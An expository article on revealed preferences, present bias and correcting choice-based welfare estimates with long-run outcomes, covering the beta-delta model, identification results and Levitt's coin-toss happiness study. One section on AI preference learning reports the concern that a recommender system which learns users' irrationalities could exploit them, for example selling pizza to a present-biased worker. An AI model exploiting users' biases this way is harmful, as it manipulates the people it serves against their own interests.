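# Correcting revealed preferences for short-term bias with long-run outcome data

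## What a choice shows, and what the years afterwards add

On Monday an office worker orders a salad for Tuesday's lunch. On Tuesday, when she is hungry and pizza is available, she switches to pizza, and by four o'clock she wishes she had kept the salad. Economists infer what people want from what they choose and call this a revealed preference, but her Monday and Tuesday choices reveal opposite preferences.

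Choices about smoking, saving and schooling can bring immediate pleasure or relief but cause harm that can take decades to appear. Some researchers therefore study long-run outcomes alongside choices, such as a person's health, income or life satisfaction well after the choice. An outcome-based correction uses both kinds of evidence to revise an estimate of what someone values.

### Reading wants from choices

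Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, traces the habit of inferring wants from choices to two economists. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economics should keep out of ethics and human goals. Six years later Paul Samuelson tried to build the theory of the consumer only on observable acts, such as purchases, because preferences can't be seen. He required only that choices be consistent. A shopper who takes apples when she could have had pears must not, on another occasion, take pears when she could have had apples. If her choices pass that kind of test, an economist can rank everything she might buy without asking about her motives.

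Economists then came to treat the ranking as a guide to what is good for the shopper, which is a much larger claim. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) sets out the three premises behind it: each person is the best judge of her own wellbeing, a single stable set of preferences governs her judgements, and she chooses in line with them. The premises are attractive because anyone who accepts them can estimate how much a tax helps or hurts people from a few measurable quantities, such as how far purchases fall when the price rises.

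Designers of social media feeds and recommendation systems rely on a rougher version of the same inference. When they rank posts by predicted clicks, they treat a click as evidence of what the user wants. They can log clicks and viewing time from every user within seconds and at almost no cost, whereas few users would answer a survey about whether their evening was well spent.

Inferring a preference from a choice is often harmless. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) see no reason to doubt that a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla prefers chocolate. They are more cautious about a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Workers in surveys rate those shares as safer than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect confusion about risk as much as any preference. The paper lists five warning signs that a choice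 may not reflect a person's interests: she accepted a default, the options were complicated, she had little experience of them, someone was marketing to her, or the costs and benefits fell at different times, as with the office worker's lunch.

### Present bias in two parameters

Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now, so that people reverse their plans when the moment comes. (Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer "present focus", since "bias" assumes that the extra weight is a mistake.) The usual model, which economists took up widely after David Laibson's work in the 1990s, gives a person at any moment the following total:

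U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the pleasure or displeasure felt now, u₁ is that felt one period later, and so on. The ordinary discount factor, δ, reduces utility a little more with each period of delay. β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, reduces all future utility by the same additional factor, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years.

Ordinary discounting cannot explain short-term impatience by itself. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If this came from the ordinary discount factor, δ, it would compound over a year to 0.99^365, or about 0.026, and the person would care roughly forty times more about now than about a year from now. Nobody is that impatient over a year, though plenty of people are noticeably impatient over a day.

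Suppose the pizza brings pleasure worth 8 at lunch and harm worth 10 later, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1.

On the spot: 8 − 0.7 × 10 = +1, so she accepts.

A day ahead: 0.7 × (8 − 10) = −1.4, so she refuses.

On Monday, the pleasure and harm of eating the pizza are both in the future, so β multiplies both and cannot change which is larger. On Tuesday, the pleasure is immediate, so β multiplies only the harm. With these amounts, she accepts on Tuesday whenever β is below 0.8, but no value of β would make her accept on Monday. Setting β to 1 gives 8 − 10 = −2, so eating the pizza makes her worse off under the long-run criterion, which judges a person's welfare by the preferences she holds when no option is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour this criterion, but other economists dispute it.

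The textbook example of present bias uses money. In Ostapiuk's version, most people would rather have $105 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet almost everyone takes $100 today over $105 tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin think money is poorly suited to testing present bias, because the model is about when people feel pleasure, and someone who is not short of cash can enjoy herself today whenever the payment arrives.

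Food is a better test, and the evidence from it is mixed. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a free delivery scheme through grocery stores in Chicago and Los Angeles. Their 389 customers ordered from a list of twenty foods a week ahead. On the day, the delivery person brought the order and, without warning, some extra foods, and offered up to four exchanges. Forty-six percent of customers exchanged something, and their final baskets held fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories. In later weeks the researchers offered a commitment device, which is a way for people to restrict or penalise their own later choices. In this case, it meant giving up the chance to exchange. Fifty-three percent took it, but the share was 44 percent among customers who had changed their first order and 60 percent among those who had kept to it. The customers with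 more reason to commit were therefore less likely to do so, apparently because many of them do not expect to change their minds.

Danzer and Zeidler (2024), in *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, found no such drift in a Bavarian college canteen, where 73 students chose lunches a week ahead and again on the day. On the day, the students moved towards unhealthier main dishes but healthier desserts, and the two shifts cancelled out across the whole meal. A student's impatience over money also didn't predict impatience over food. The sample is small and the students knew they were in a study. But they ate their lunch immediately, while the grocery customers ate most of their food over the following three days, so the canteen choice is a closer test of pleasure now against health later than an exchange at the door. It seems researchers should establish present bias for each kind of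 choice rather than assume it wherever people do things that are bad for them.

### What a later measurement can add

Tuesday's order by itself shows only that the pleasure mattered more to the office worker than the harm she expected. A colleague who had no present bias but loved pizza would have ordered the same. If an observer knows that the pleasure was worth 8 and later learns that the harm came to 10, the observer can infer that the office worker either gave the harm less than 0.8 of its full weight or expected less harm than she got. The correction can also go the other way. If the harm had come to only 6, the pizza would have been the better lunch, at 8 − 6 = +2, and Monday's salad would have been the mistake.

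People can give a harm too little weight or fail to expect it, and long-run outcomes alone do not show which error occurred. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, stress the second error, arguing that people forecast their own feelings badly, partly because they underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did much to spread the β and δ model, warn that economists now blame present bias for behaviour with other causes. They suspect that differences in how much people smoke owe far more to taste, price and the company people kept when young than to present bias.

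It is also ambiguous what the numbers 8 and 10 measure. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin separate two meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which an observer infers from those choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad life feels as it happens, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

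Kahneman and colleagues calculate the experienced utility of a whole episode by adding up its moments, giving a moment the same weight whenever it occurs. In the notation above, this sets both β and δ to 1. Their method applies where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that feeling is the right standard. They do not claim that feeling is all that matters in life.

### The four steps of a correction

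To correct a revealed preference with outcome data, a researcher records the choice, measures later outcomes, estimates what part of them the choice caused, and infers from that part what the person values. Each step can fail in a different way. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite Stutzer and Frey, who suspected that people choose homes badly because they misjudge how a long commute will feel. Here the choice is the home, and the outcome is how satisfied commuters say they are. If the commute itself lowers their satisfaction, then accepting it for a low rent makes them seem to mind commuting less than they do.

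Recorded behaviour may not reflect a meaningful choice. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans. Six months after being hired, between 25 and 43 percent of new employees had joined when they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 percent when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. The default affected enrolment so much that enrolment alone can't show whether employees wanted a pension. People can also choose differently in advance, when both pleasure and cost lie in the future, than on the spot, when one of them is immediate, as with the two lunch orders. Monthly totals make choices even harder to interpret because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, thirty small daily lapses added together can look like extreme impatience.

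Some long-run outcomes, such as blood pressure and income, have agreed units, but much of the evidence consists of wellbeing reports, in which people rate their own life satisfaction, happiness or mood, typically on a numbered scale. Someone who uses 4 out of 7 to mean "typical" may still answer 4 after her life has improved, because her idea of typical has improved too. Bernheim and Taubinsky hold that no data could separate a change in wellbeing from a change in how people use the scale. That is a strong claim, and some psychologists say they have separated the two, but the longer the gap between answers, the greater the concern that people's use of the scale has changed.

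A hindsight judgement is a different measurement, in which the person evaluates the choice itself after its consequences are known. Regret is a familiar example. Memory, however, is an unreliable record of how an experience felt. Kahneman and colleagues report on patients who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and later rated the whole procedure. The length of the procedure barely correlated with the later rating (0.03), while the average discomfort of the worst moment and the final moments predicted it well (0.67). In a follow-up with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half. The added minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what had come just before. Those who endured it remembered the procedure as less bad, even though they had suffered more in total. The researchers call such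 findings illustrative because they come from short unpleasant episodes, and it would be unsafe to assume that people misremember a career or a marriage in the same way.

The office worker never experiences the afternoon she would have had after eating the salad. That afternoon is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person under the other choice. Her regret therefore rests partly on a guess that her lunch made her sleepy, because she might have been just as sleepy after the salad.

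Comparing her with colleagues who ate salad does not settle the question, because people who choose salad differ from those who don't in other ways. *Time Preferences and Food Choice* (2023), a brief from the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago, links shoppers' willingness to wait for rewards to what they buy and eat. Patient people may also sleep more and save more. If salad eaters are healthier at sixty, some of the gap may come from their patience rather than the salad. Selection is a difference in outcomes that arises because different kinds of people make different choices, and it is the most common reason for distrusting a study that simply follows people through life.

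A randomised trial deals with selection by letting chance decide who gets which option. The groups then differ on average only in the option they got, so a later gap between them larger than luck would produce is the effect of that option. The colonoscopy study worked this way. But no researcher can order a random half of a population to smoke for thirty years. Researchers can instead use a natural experiment, in which a rule, reform or accident changes some people's choices for reasons unrelated to who they are. If the pizza oven breaks down one Tuesday, would-be pizza eaters have salad whether they are patient or not, and their afternoon can stand in for the one that pizza eaters would have had after salad. The comparison fails if the breakdown affects the afternoon in some other way, such as by causing a long queue that makes everybody late. Even when the comparison holds, it gives only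 an average for the people whom the breakdown moved from pizza to salad, not the counterfactual for an individual office worker.

It is also hard to decide where an episode ends. *Back to Kahneman*, a reply to the 1997 paper, questions how often researchers can find an episode whose value is fully independent of the episodes around it. Lunch affects how people experience the meeting that follows, and a house affects how they experience nearly everything.

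**Converting the outcome into a value.** Even if pizza does lower afternoon mood by half a point, it does not follow that the office worker values salad more. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a forgetful vegan who cooks her vegetables in olive oil although she thinks they taste better in butter. If she used butter, she would forget having done so and attribute the better taste to fresh vegetables, so she would have higher experienced utility and no guilt. She knows all this and still chooses oil, because she thinks it is wrong to eat animal products. A correction based on mood would overrule her choice even though she has made no mistake.

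Researchers can avoid that result by treating a wellbeing report as evidence of what a properly informed person would choose, instead of as a direct measure of how well her life is going. Bernheim and Taubinsky think this approach is better founded. It keeps choice as the standard and uses later experience to fill in what the chooser did not know. The lost half point then counts against the pizza only if the office worker would have ordered the salad had she known about the loss.

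## Why choices alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Suppose the office worker and a colleague would both get pleasure worth 8 from pizza. She has β = 0.7 and will suffer a harm of 10 later. He has no present bias, so his β is 1, and he will suffer a harm of only 7. At the counter, the pizza is worth this much to each of them:

Office worker: 8 − 0.7 × 10 = +1

Colleague: 8 − 1 × 7 = +1

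The office worker and her colleague both order the pizza, and by the same margin. Raising the price would not separate them, because each would stop buying once the extra cost felt at the counter passed 1. A third customer with β = 0.5 and a harm of 14 would behave the same way. Their orders depend on β multiplied by the harm, which is 7 for all three, so an observer who sees only the orders cannot work out β or the harm. By the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1, the office worker loses 2 by eating the pizza and her colleague gains 1. If the canteen stopped selling pizza, she would be better off and he would be worse off, but their past orders do not show which of them would benefit.

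Economists call two explanations observationally equivalent when they predict the same data. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) prove a general case of this equivalence in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Their observer knows how often people choose each option in every situation, over many periods, and how each option changes the situations they face later. If she sets the pleasure of one reference option to zero, then for any values of β and δ, exactly one set of pleasures reproduces all the data.

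The proof works backwards from the last period. Nothing follows that period, so people's choices in it reveal their pleasures directly. For the period before, the observer works out what the future is worth, discounts it by the β and δ she has assumed, and attributes the rest of the choice to immediate pleasure. She repeats this until she reaches the first period. An observer who assumes that β is 0.5 and one who assumes it is 1 will both fit the data perfectly, but they will disagree about how much people enjoy things.

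### Happiness can depend on the menu

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, conclude more broadly that even if people never make mistakes, their choices from a menu reveal only how they rank the items on it, not how they rank facing that menu against facing another. People may care about the menu itself, for instance because they dislike being tempted.

If we add 1,000 to a person's happiness with every item on one menu, her favourite item there stays the same and so does her behaviour, but facing that menu now makes her happier than facing any other. The theorem is that an observer can do this for any menu and remain consistent with any record of choices, including choices between menus. Choices alone therefore never show which situation makes a person better off.

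Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with a deliberately absurd case. A woman is happiest when a painful early death is her only option, less happy when she eats cake but could have chosen death, and least happy when she chooses death but could have had cake. She therefore takes the cake whenever she can. She also picks a menu with cake over one without it, because being offered both menus already gives her a way to avoid death, and she wanted to have no way to avoid it. We can rule out such preferences by common sense, but not by observing her choices.

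The usual solution is to assume that happiness with an item doesn't depend on what else was available. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is often good enough, and they still regard choices as a primary source of evidence about wellbeing. But the assumption is less safe in some cases. A person who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give out of guilt and wish that nobody had asked. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. This could mean that they hardly mind getting less than the stranger, or that they mind a good deal but dislike hurting a stranger even more. When George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people how they would feel about various settlements, people reported less satisfaction if the other side got more money. Kőszegi and Rabin see no reason to assume that the choices are a better guide to wellbeing than these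 reports.

The same ambiguity affects self-control. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe two kinds of people who would be happier without access to candy. One naively expects to resist it. The other knows she will give in but finds it humiliating to admit that she needs a restriction. Both refuse every commitment device, but only the naive one is making a mistake. An observer can find out whether removing the candy would help them, without knowing which kind they are, by measuring how happy they are with and without access to it.

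With an added assumption, choices can reveal some mistakes. In another of their examples, a woman has just seen a coin land heads three times. She prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The bet she rejects is worth more on a fair coin, and she picks it when she has seen no earlier flips. If a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that tails is due. After three heads, she also prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples because she likes oranges better, not because she wants less fruit.

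Kőszegi and Rabin suggest a similar test for self-control. A person attaches a penny to either the candy or the apple, then chooses which to eat. If she puts the penny on the apple and eats the candy, she has given up a free penny, which suggests that she expected to eat the apple. The test can expose a wrong forecast, but they concede that it is harder to say whether she would be better off without the option of candy.

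### Separating goals from decision rules

AI researchers face this problem when they write programs to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, warns that a system trained on human behaviour may wrongly treat people's irrationalities as values and optimise for those irrationalities.

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had earlier shown, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), why watching more behaviour does not remove the danger. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a decision rule that turns the goal into action. An observer sees only the behaviour. The office worker's lunches fit a goal of eating exactly what she eats, combined with a perfectly rational rule. They also fit the opposite goal, combined with a rule of always doing what serves it worst, or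 no goal at all, combined with a rule that lists her actions. Each pair reproduces everything she has done and predicts the same behaviour in future.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that reproduces her behaviour must contain enough information to describe that behaviour, and the three odd pairs need hardly any more. A realistic account of her values, hunger and lapses of attention needs at least as much information, and probably a good deal more. A preference for short explanations therefore gives no reason to choose the realistic account and may count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which cannot be inferred from behaviour.

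Some assumptions are still better than others. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that an economist could explain the coin bets without assuming the woman made a mistake, by supposing that she likes betting on tails after three heads. They prefer the mistaken belief because it predicts what she will do in new situations, whereas the economist has to invent the special taste after seeing what she did. That is a good reason, but it depends on knowing something about human psychology beyond this woman's choices.

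Early attempts to build knowledge of biases into algorithms had mixed success. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), gave their program a model of people who discount the future inconsistently. In one simulated town, a walker heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although the shop had another branch closer to where he started. A program that allows for temptation can infer that he had meant to eat at the café, while one that assumes consistent choice struggles to explain his route. The accuracy of the inference depends on which biases the programmers included.

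Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), tried to learn a person's decision rule from behaviour. They still had to assume either that the person's goals were already known in some tasks or that the person was close to rational. In simulations, learning the rule could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the method required replacing an exact planner with an approximate one, which reduced accuracy more than learning the rule improved it.

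A program that succeeded would also carry a risk. Armstrong reports that he and Rebecca Gorman studied a model recommendation system and concluded that an AI is more dangerous when it has learned people's irrationalities than when it has learned their values. For example, a system that has learned the office worker's β can use it to sell her pizza.

### Inferring β from ordinary purchases

An economist can narrow the possibilities by finding something that changes the future value of an option without changing the pleasure of taking it now. Abbring and colleagues use margarine as an example. Households may get used to the brand they bought last, so buying brand A today can affect how much they enjoy each brand later. The price of rival brand B doesn't change how much a household enjoys A today, but it helps the household predict B's later prices and so judge whether getting used to A is a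 good idea. In the model, if a change in B's price affects how often households buy A relative to spreads other than margarine, it is only because they are looking ahead.

How far people look ahead depends on β and δ. A decision one period before the end has consequences one step away, which people discount by βδ, so it can identify only the product βδ. A decision one period earlier also has consequences two steps away, which people discount by βδ². Comparing the two decisions can recover δ, and then β. Over longer horizons, several pairs of values may satisfy the equations, though Abbring and colleagues prove that the number of pairs is finite under certain conditions. Their method also assumes that people correctly foresee their own present bias, which excludes anyone who naively expects to resist future temptation.

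Separating β from δ is also difficult in practice. Simulations show that a realistic amount of data gives a precise estimate of their product, βδ, but imprecise estimates of each, because the two have nearly the same effect in the equations. An earlier study of the margarine purchases, which fixed β at 1, estimated δ at 0.41 a week. Taken literally, households cared less than half as much about next week as about this one. Part of that impatience could be present bias, but the later paper does not determine whether it is. Abbring and Iskhakov released that paper in 2025, after Daljord's death, without estimates of β because they could no longer access the data.

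### Asking people twice

Abbring and colleagues recommend building methods more directly around preference reversals, and the canteen example shows the appeal. The office worker and her colleague both order the pizza on Tuesday, so we cannot tell them apart from those orders. When they order on Monday, a day ahead, the office worker refuses the pizza, while her colleague values it at 8 − 7 = +1 and accepts.

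A change in someone's choice reveals a bias only if nothing else changes between the two choices. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered people a choice of snacks a week ahead and then, without warning, let them choose again on the day. About 50 percent chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20 percent did on the day. Many economists cite the result as a standard case of time inconsistency. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no present bias could produce both percentages.

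On the day, each of these people has an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and a 20 percent chance of feeling so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't yet know how she will feel should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one is worth 0.2 less on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2). Suppose 38 percent of people don't know in advance how they will feel and the other 62 percent do. Then 38 percent plus a fifth of 62 percent, or about 50 percent, choose the healthy snack in advance, and 20 percent choose it on the day. About 30 percent switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though everyone made the best choice for themselves given what they knew at the time.

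Strack and Taubinsky prove what data would rule out consistent preferences as an explanation. Their main theorem covers choices between two options, and choices along a scale on which each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it. In both cases, consistent preferences can explain any complete advance ranking unless people who prefer one option to another in advance always reverse that preference on the day. A strong tendency to reverse it is not enough. They know of no study of this kind whose data meet this standard.

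Estimates of β are just as fragile. In a stylised example based on a work experiment, people plan to do half of a task on a given day and half later, but when the day comes they do an average of 45 percent. Strack and Taubinsky fit these data under seven accounts of what people learn and when, each with two assumptions about how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. The usual account gives a β of 0.82 or 0.67, depending on the effort assumption. Across all fourteen versions, β ranges from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, which would mean weighting the future far more than the present.

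Changes of mood and circumstance seem to matter in practice too. In the grocery-delivery study, customers' tendency to switch towards unhealthier food on one occasion correlated at only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency on another. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people explain only 4 to 11 percent of the variation. They don't dismiss such experiments, and they doubt that coincidence explains why most reported reversals go towards immediate gratification. But these reversals are weaker evidence of inconsistency than earlier researchers believed when they treated them as proof.

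A better design asks people to price their choices in money they will receive later. Suppose that when a person chooses in advance, she would give up $1 of later money to have the healthy snack. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80 percent of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20 percent of the time. Her average value for the healthy snack on the day is 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20. If her hunger doesn't affect what later money is worth to her, consistent preferences would have kept the average at $1.

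Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used a similar method with unpleasant tasks, asking people how much work they would do for pay that arrived later. Someone with β = 0.7 should demand about 43 percent more pay for the same work done immediately, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43. Strack and Taubinsky find the assumptions plausible in that experiment. The assumptions would be much less plausible for large sums and long delays, because a person's finances might change in the meantime. Even a clear rejection of time consistency doesn't establish present bias, since people who underestimate how tiring a task will be, or for whom resisting temptation takes effort, can produce similar data.

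Commitment devices don't remove the ambiguity, because a present-biased person may refuse one to stay flexible, and some people sign up for one by mistake. Strack and Taubinsky show that adding commitment decisions to a choice-revision experiment can narrow the range of possible values of β but doesn't identify a single value. Even if we knew β precisely, we would still have to decide whether to judge the office worker's welfare by the long-run criterion.

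### Looking inside the brain

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers whether brain measurements could answer questions that behaviour leaves open. In one theory of teenage smoking, smokers carry out a stable plan that takes future addiction into account. In another, cues such as the sight of a cigarette temporarily override their long-run interests. Zhu argues that both theories can predict the same uptake of smoking, the same response to expected price changes and the same stated wish to stop.

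Brain data could in principle separate the two theories. Some dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, and the theories imply different patterns of such surprises for the same cigarettes. Researchers would have to test both theories in the same setting and decide beforehand how the measured signal translates into the quantity in the theory. Zhu finds that existing studies of adolescents meet neither condition. The paper is conceptual and has no new brain data, but its main point would hold with better scanners too. Even if a scan showed that a cue triggered the purchase of a cigarette, someone would still have to argue that the smoker's calmer preferences should count for more than the ones she had at the shop counter.

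### What outcomes add

Outcome data can supply the harm that the canteen's till could not record. Suppose an observer knows that the pizza gave each customer pleasure worth 8, and that each would have accepted an extra cost of at most 1 at the counter. Each customer therefore counted the future harm as 7 when choosing. If the observer later measures a harm of 10 for the office worker and 7 for her colleague, β is 7/10 = 0.7 for her and 7/7 = 1 for him.

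The calculation assumes that both of them foresaw the harm, since the observer cannot distinguish present bias from a bad forecast using outcomes alone. He can still judge the office worker's lunch, because the pizza leaves her worse off by 2 whichever error she made. But he needs to know which error it was before he offers help, because a warning would be enough for someone who was misinformed, while a present-biased person would learn nothing new from it.

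The observer also has to deal with selection if he compares pizza eaters with salad eaters. Kőszegi and Rabin call this "the mother of all selection problems". Economists who assume rational choice are committed to the view that people who choose differently from the same menu have different preferences, so the two groups differ by assumption. They recommend comparing everyone who faces one menu with everyone who faces another. If a share p of customers eat pizza where both lunches are available, the comparison is between

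p × (happiness of pizza eaters) + (1 − p) × (happiness of salad eaters)

and the average happiness of customers at a canteen that serves only salad. The customers of the two canteens must be alike in other respects, as in a trial or a good natural experiment. Because the comparison includes everyone, it also captures the relief of people whom the pizza used to tempt and the annoyance of people who miss it.

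The comparison does not require a theory of how people decide, so it does not require an estimate of β. The researcher must instead assume that the measured outcome, whether happiness, health or income, is what makes a person's life go better. Kőszegi and Rabin share the common doubt that anyone can yet measure happiness with confidence. They would still use such measures where they improve on intuition, because every economist who has inferred welfare from choices has already relied on an assumption that choices could not test.

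## Life changes decided by a coin toss

In 2013, Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened a website for people who could not make up their minds. They could toss a virtual coin over whether to leave a job, end a relationship, go on a diet or dye their hair. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports what they did and how happy they were two and six months later.

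Visitors picked a decision from a menu or wrote their own. Before the toss, they rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. About 30 percent also named a friend or relative who could report on them later. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least two months, but nobody had to comply.

In about a year, visitors made 22,511 usable tosses. Levitt separated large decisions from small ones by having outsiders rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. He set the cutoff between moving (3.45 on average) and going on a diet (3.0). The most common large decisions were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), break up with a partner (1,686) or go back to school (1,203).

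Two months after the toss, about 63 percent of participants had acted in line with the coin, compared with the about 50 percent expected if it had made no difference. After Levitt adjusted for participants' characteristics, heads raised the share who made a change by 25 percentage points overall. The increase was 36 points for small decisions and 11 for large ones, and the figure for large decisions was the same at six months.

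### From the coin to an effect on happiness

The simplest analysis would compare people who made a change with people who didn't. Six months after a large decision, those who had made the change were about 1 point happier on a scale from 1 to 10. (The working paper, Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2016), gives the scale as 1 to 10. Levitt sometimes describes it as a seven-point scale in the published article, but the average answer at six months was above 7.)

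That comparison is subject to selection bias. The people who made changes were younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married, and they probably differed in ways that no survey recorded. For example, someone with a better job offer is more likely to quit and may be happier anyway. Levitt adds that the comparison includes happy couples who would never consider divorce and miserable couples who are certain to divorce, and that we can learn little from either about people who are undecided.

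As in any randomised trial, the coin toss prevents selection bias provided that the researcher compares everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, including those who ignored the result. Leaving those people out would reintroduce the bias, because people choose whether to follow the coin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 people who get tails make a change, and 52 of 100 who get heads do. Six months later, mean happiness is 6.8 in the tails group and 7.0 in the heads group.

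Effect per induced change = (7.0 − 6.8) / (0.52 − 0.40) = 0.2 / 0.12 ≈ 1.7 points

We divide because the coin affected only some people's decisions. In each group of 100, about 40 people would change whatever the coin showed, 48 would stay whatever it showed, and 12 would do what it suggested. The first 88 act the same way after heads as after tails, so they add the same amount of happiness to both groups. The heads group has 100 × 0.2 = 20 more points of happiness in total, and all 20 must come from the 12 people whose decision depended on the coin, which is about 1.7 points each.

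The calculation assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the coin suggests, and that the toss affects happiness only through the decision. Even if both assumptions hold, the 1.7 points apply only to the 12 people whose decision depended on the coin. Nobody can identify them individually, because each person sees only one result.

Levitt's actual estimates, in points on the happiness scale, were as follows.

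| Decisions | Raw gap, 2 months | Effect per induced change, 2 months | Raw gap, 6 months | Effect per induced change, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.01 | 2.15 |
| Small | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| All | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The raw gap is the difference in happiness between people who made a change and people who didn't. For large decisions at six months, the coin-based estimate is about twice the raw gap, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.4. For small decisions, people who made a change were slightly happier than those who didn't, but the coin-based estimates show no gain from changing.

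Heads increased the share of people making a large change by only 11 percentage points, so the estimate of 2.15 points means that the heads group as a whole was only about 0.24 points happier than the tails group. Levitt had six-month answers from 2,874 people facing large decisions, so the decision depended on the coin for only about 320 of them.

The estimates for single decisions are much less reliable. Quitting a job appears to add 5.2 points and breaking up 2.7, but the 95 percent intervals run from about 0.7 to 9.7 and from 0.2 to 5.2. For moving at two months, heads raised the share who moved by only 0.4 percentage points, and dividing by such a small number gives an effect of 56 points on a ten-point scale. *Randomised experiment*, a commentary from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that the job and break-up figures are probably too high because they are the largest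 of the many that Levitt tested. He tested 20 decisions at two dates, so chance alone would produce about two statistically significant results. The pooled estimate for large decisions is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Could the toss itself affect happiness?

A coin toss may strengthen people's preferences as well as push them towards one option. In *Catalyzing decisions*, Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019) asked 78 people to choose a five-course restaurant meal, with a coin toss before each course. Half treated the coin as a suggestion and half ignored it. Immediately after the tosses, the first group felt more strongly about which dish they preferred (3.9 on a seven-point scale, against 2.1 for those who ignored the coin). They did not tend to order the dish the coin suggested.

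Jaffé and Greifeneder's *This outcome feels right!* (2021) found that people's feelings about a coin toss's result reflect their earlier preferences. People rated art posters and, weeks later, chose between pairs they had rated almost equally. They liked the coin's result more when it pointed to the poster they had rated higher. But tossing a coin did not reliably lead them to choose the higher-rated poster more often.

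If the toss only helps someone notice that she wants to stay in her job, she will stay after heads or tails, and Levitt's method allows for this. But it doesn't account for any effect of heads on the mood of people who don't change. Someone who gets heads and stays might spend months feeling that she lost her nerve, which would make the estimate too low. She might equally feel relieved to have settled the matter, which would make it too high. If heads by itself raised average happiness by 0.05 points, the estimate in the invented example would rise by 0.05 / 0.12, or about 0.4 points.

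### The people who stopped answering

Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six, or about 36 percent of the number of tosses. Of the participants missing at six months, 3,655 never received the survey because the study ended first, and the rest had the chance to answer but didn't. The loss of the first group is fairly harmless, because when they joined probably had little to do with whether a change made them happy.

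Losing respondents can bias any study that follows people over time, even a perfectly randomised one. Suppose the toss makes no difference to anyone's happiness, and half of each group would answer 8 and half would answer 6. After heads, 80 percent of the happier people reply but only 60 percent of the less happy do, perhaps because they don't want to discuss a change that went badly. After tails, 70 percent of both reply. Both groups have an overall response rate of 70 percent, so nothing looks wrong. But mean happiness among those who reply is 7.14 after heads and 7.0 after tails. Dividing this gap of 0.14 by 0.12, the difference between the groups in the share who made the change, gives an estimated effect of about 1.2 points, although the true effect is zero.

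Levitt could check for this pattern using friends' reports, because a friend could describe a participant who had stopped replying. Of the participants facing large decisions whose friends rated them happier than average, 77 percent answered the six-month survey after heads and 75 percent after tails. Of those rated less happy, 66 percent answered after heads and 63 percent after tails. Happier people were more likely to answer, but by a similar margin after heads and after tails, so this does little to bias the comparison between the two.

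That is reassuring, but the check covers only 478 people, all of whom had a friend willing to fill in a survey. It is too imprecise to rule out an imbalance half the size of the invented one, which would still add about 0.6 points. Levitt also found an imbalance of this kind for small decisions at six months.

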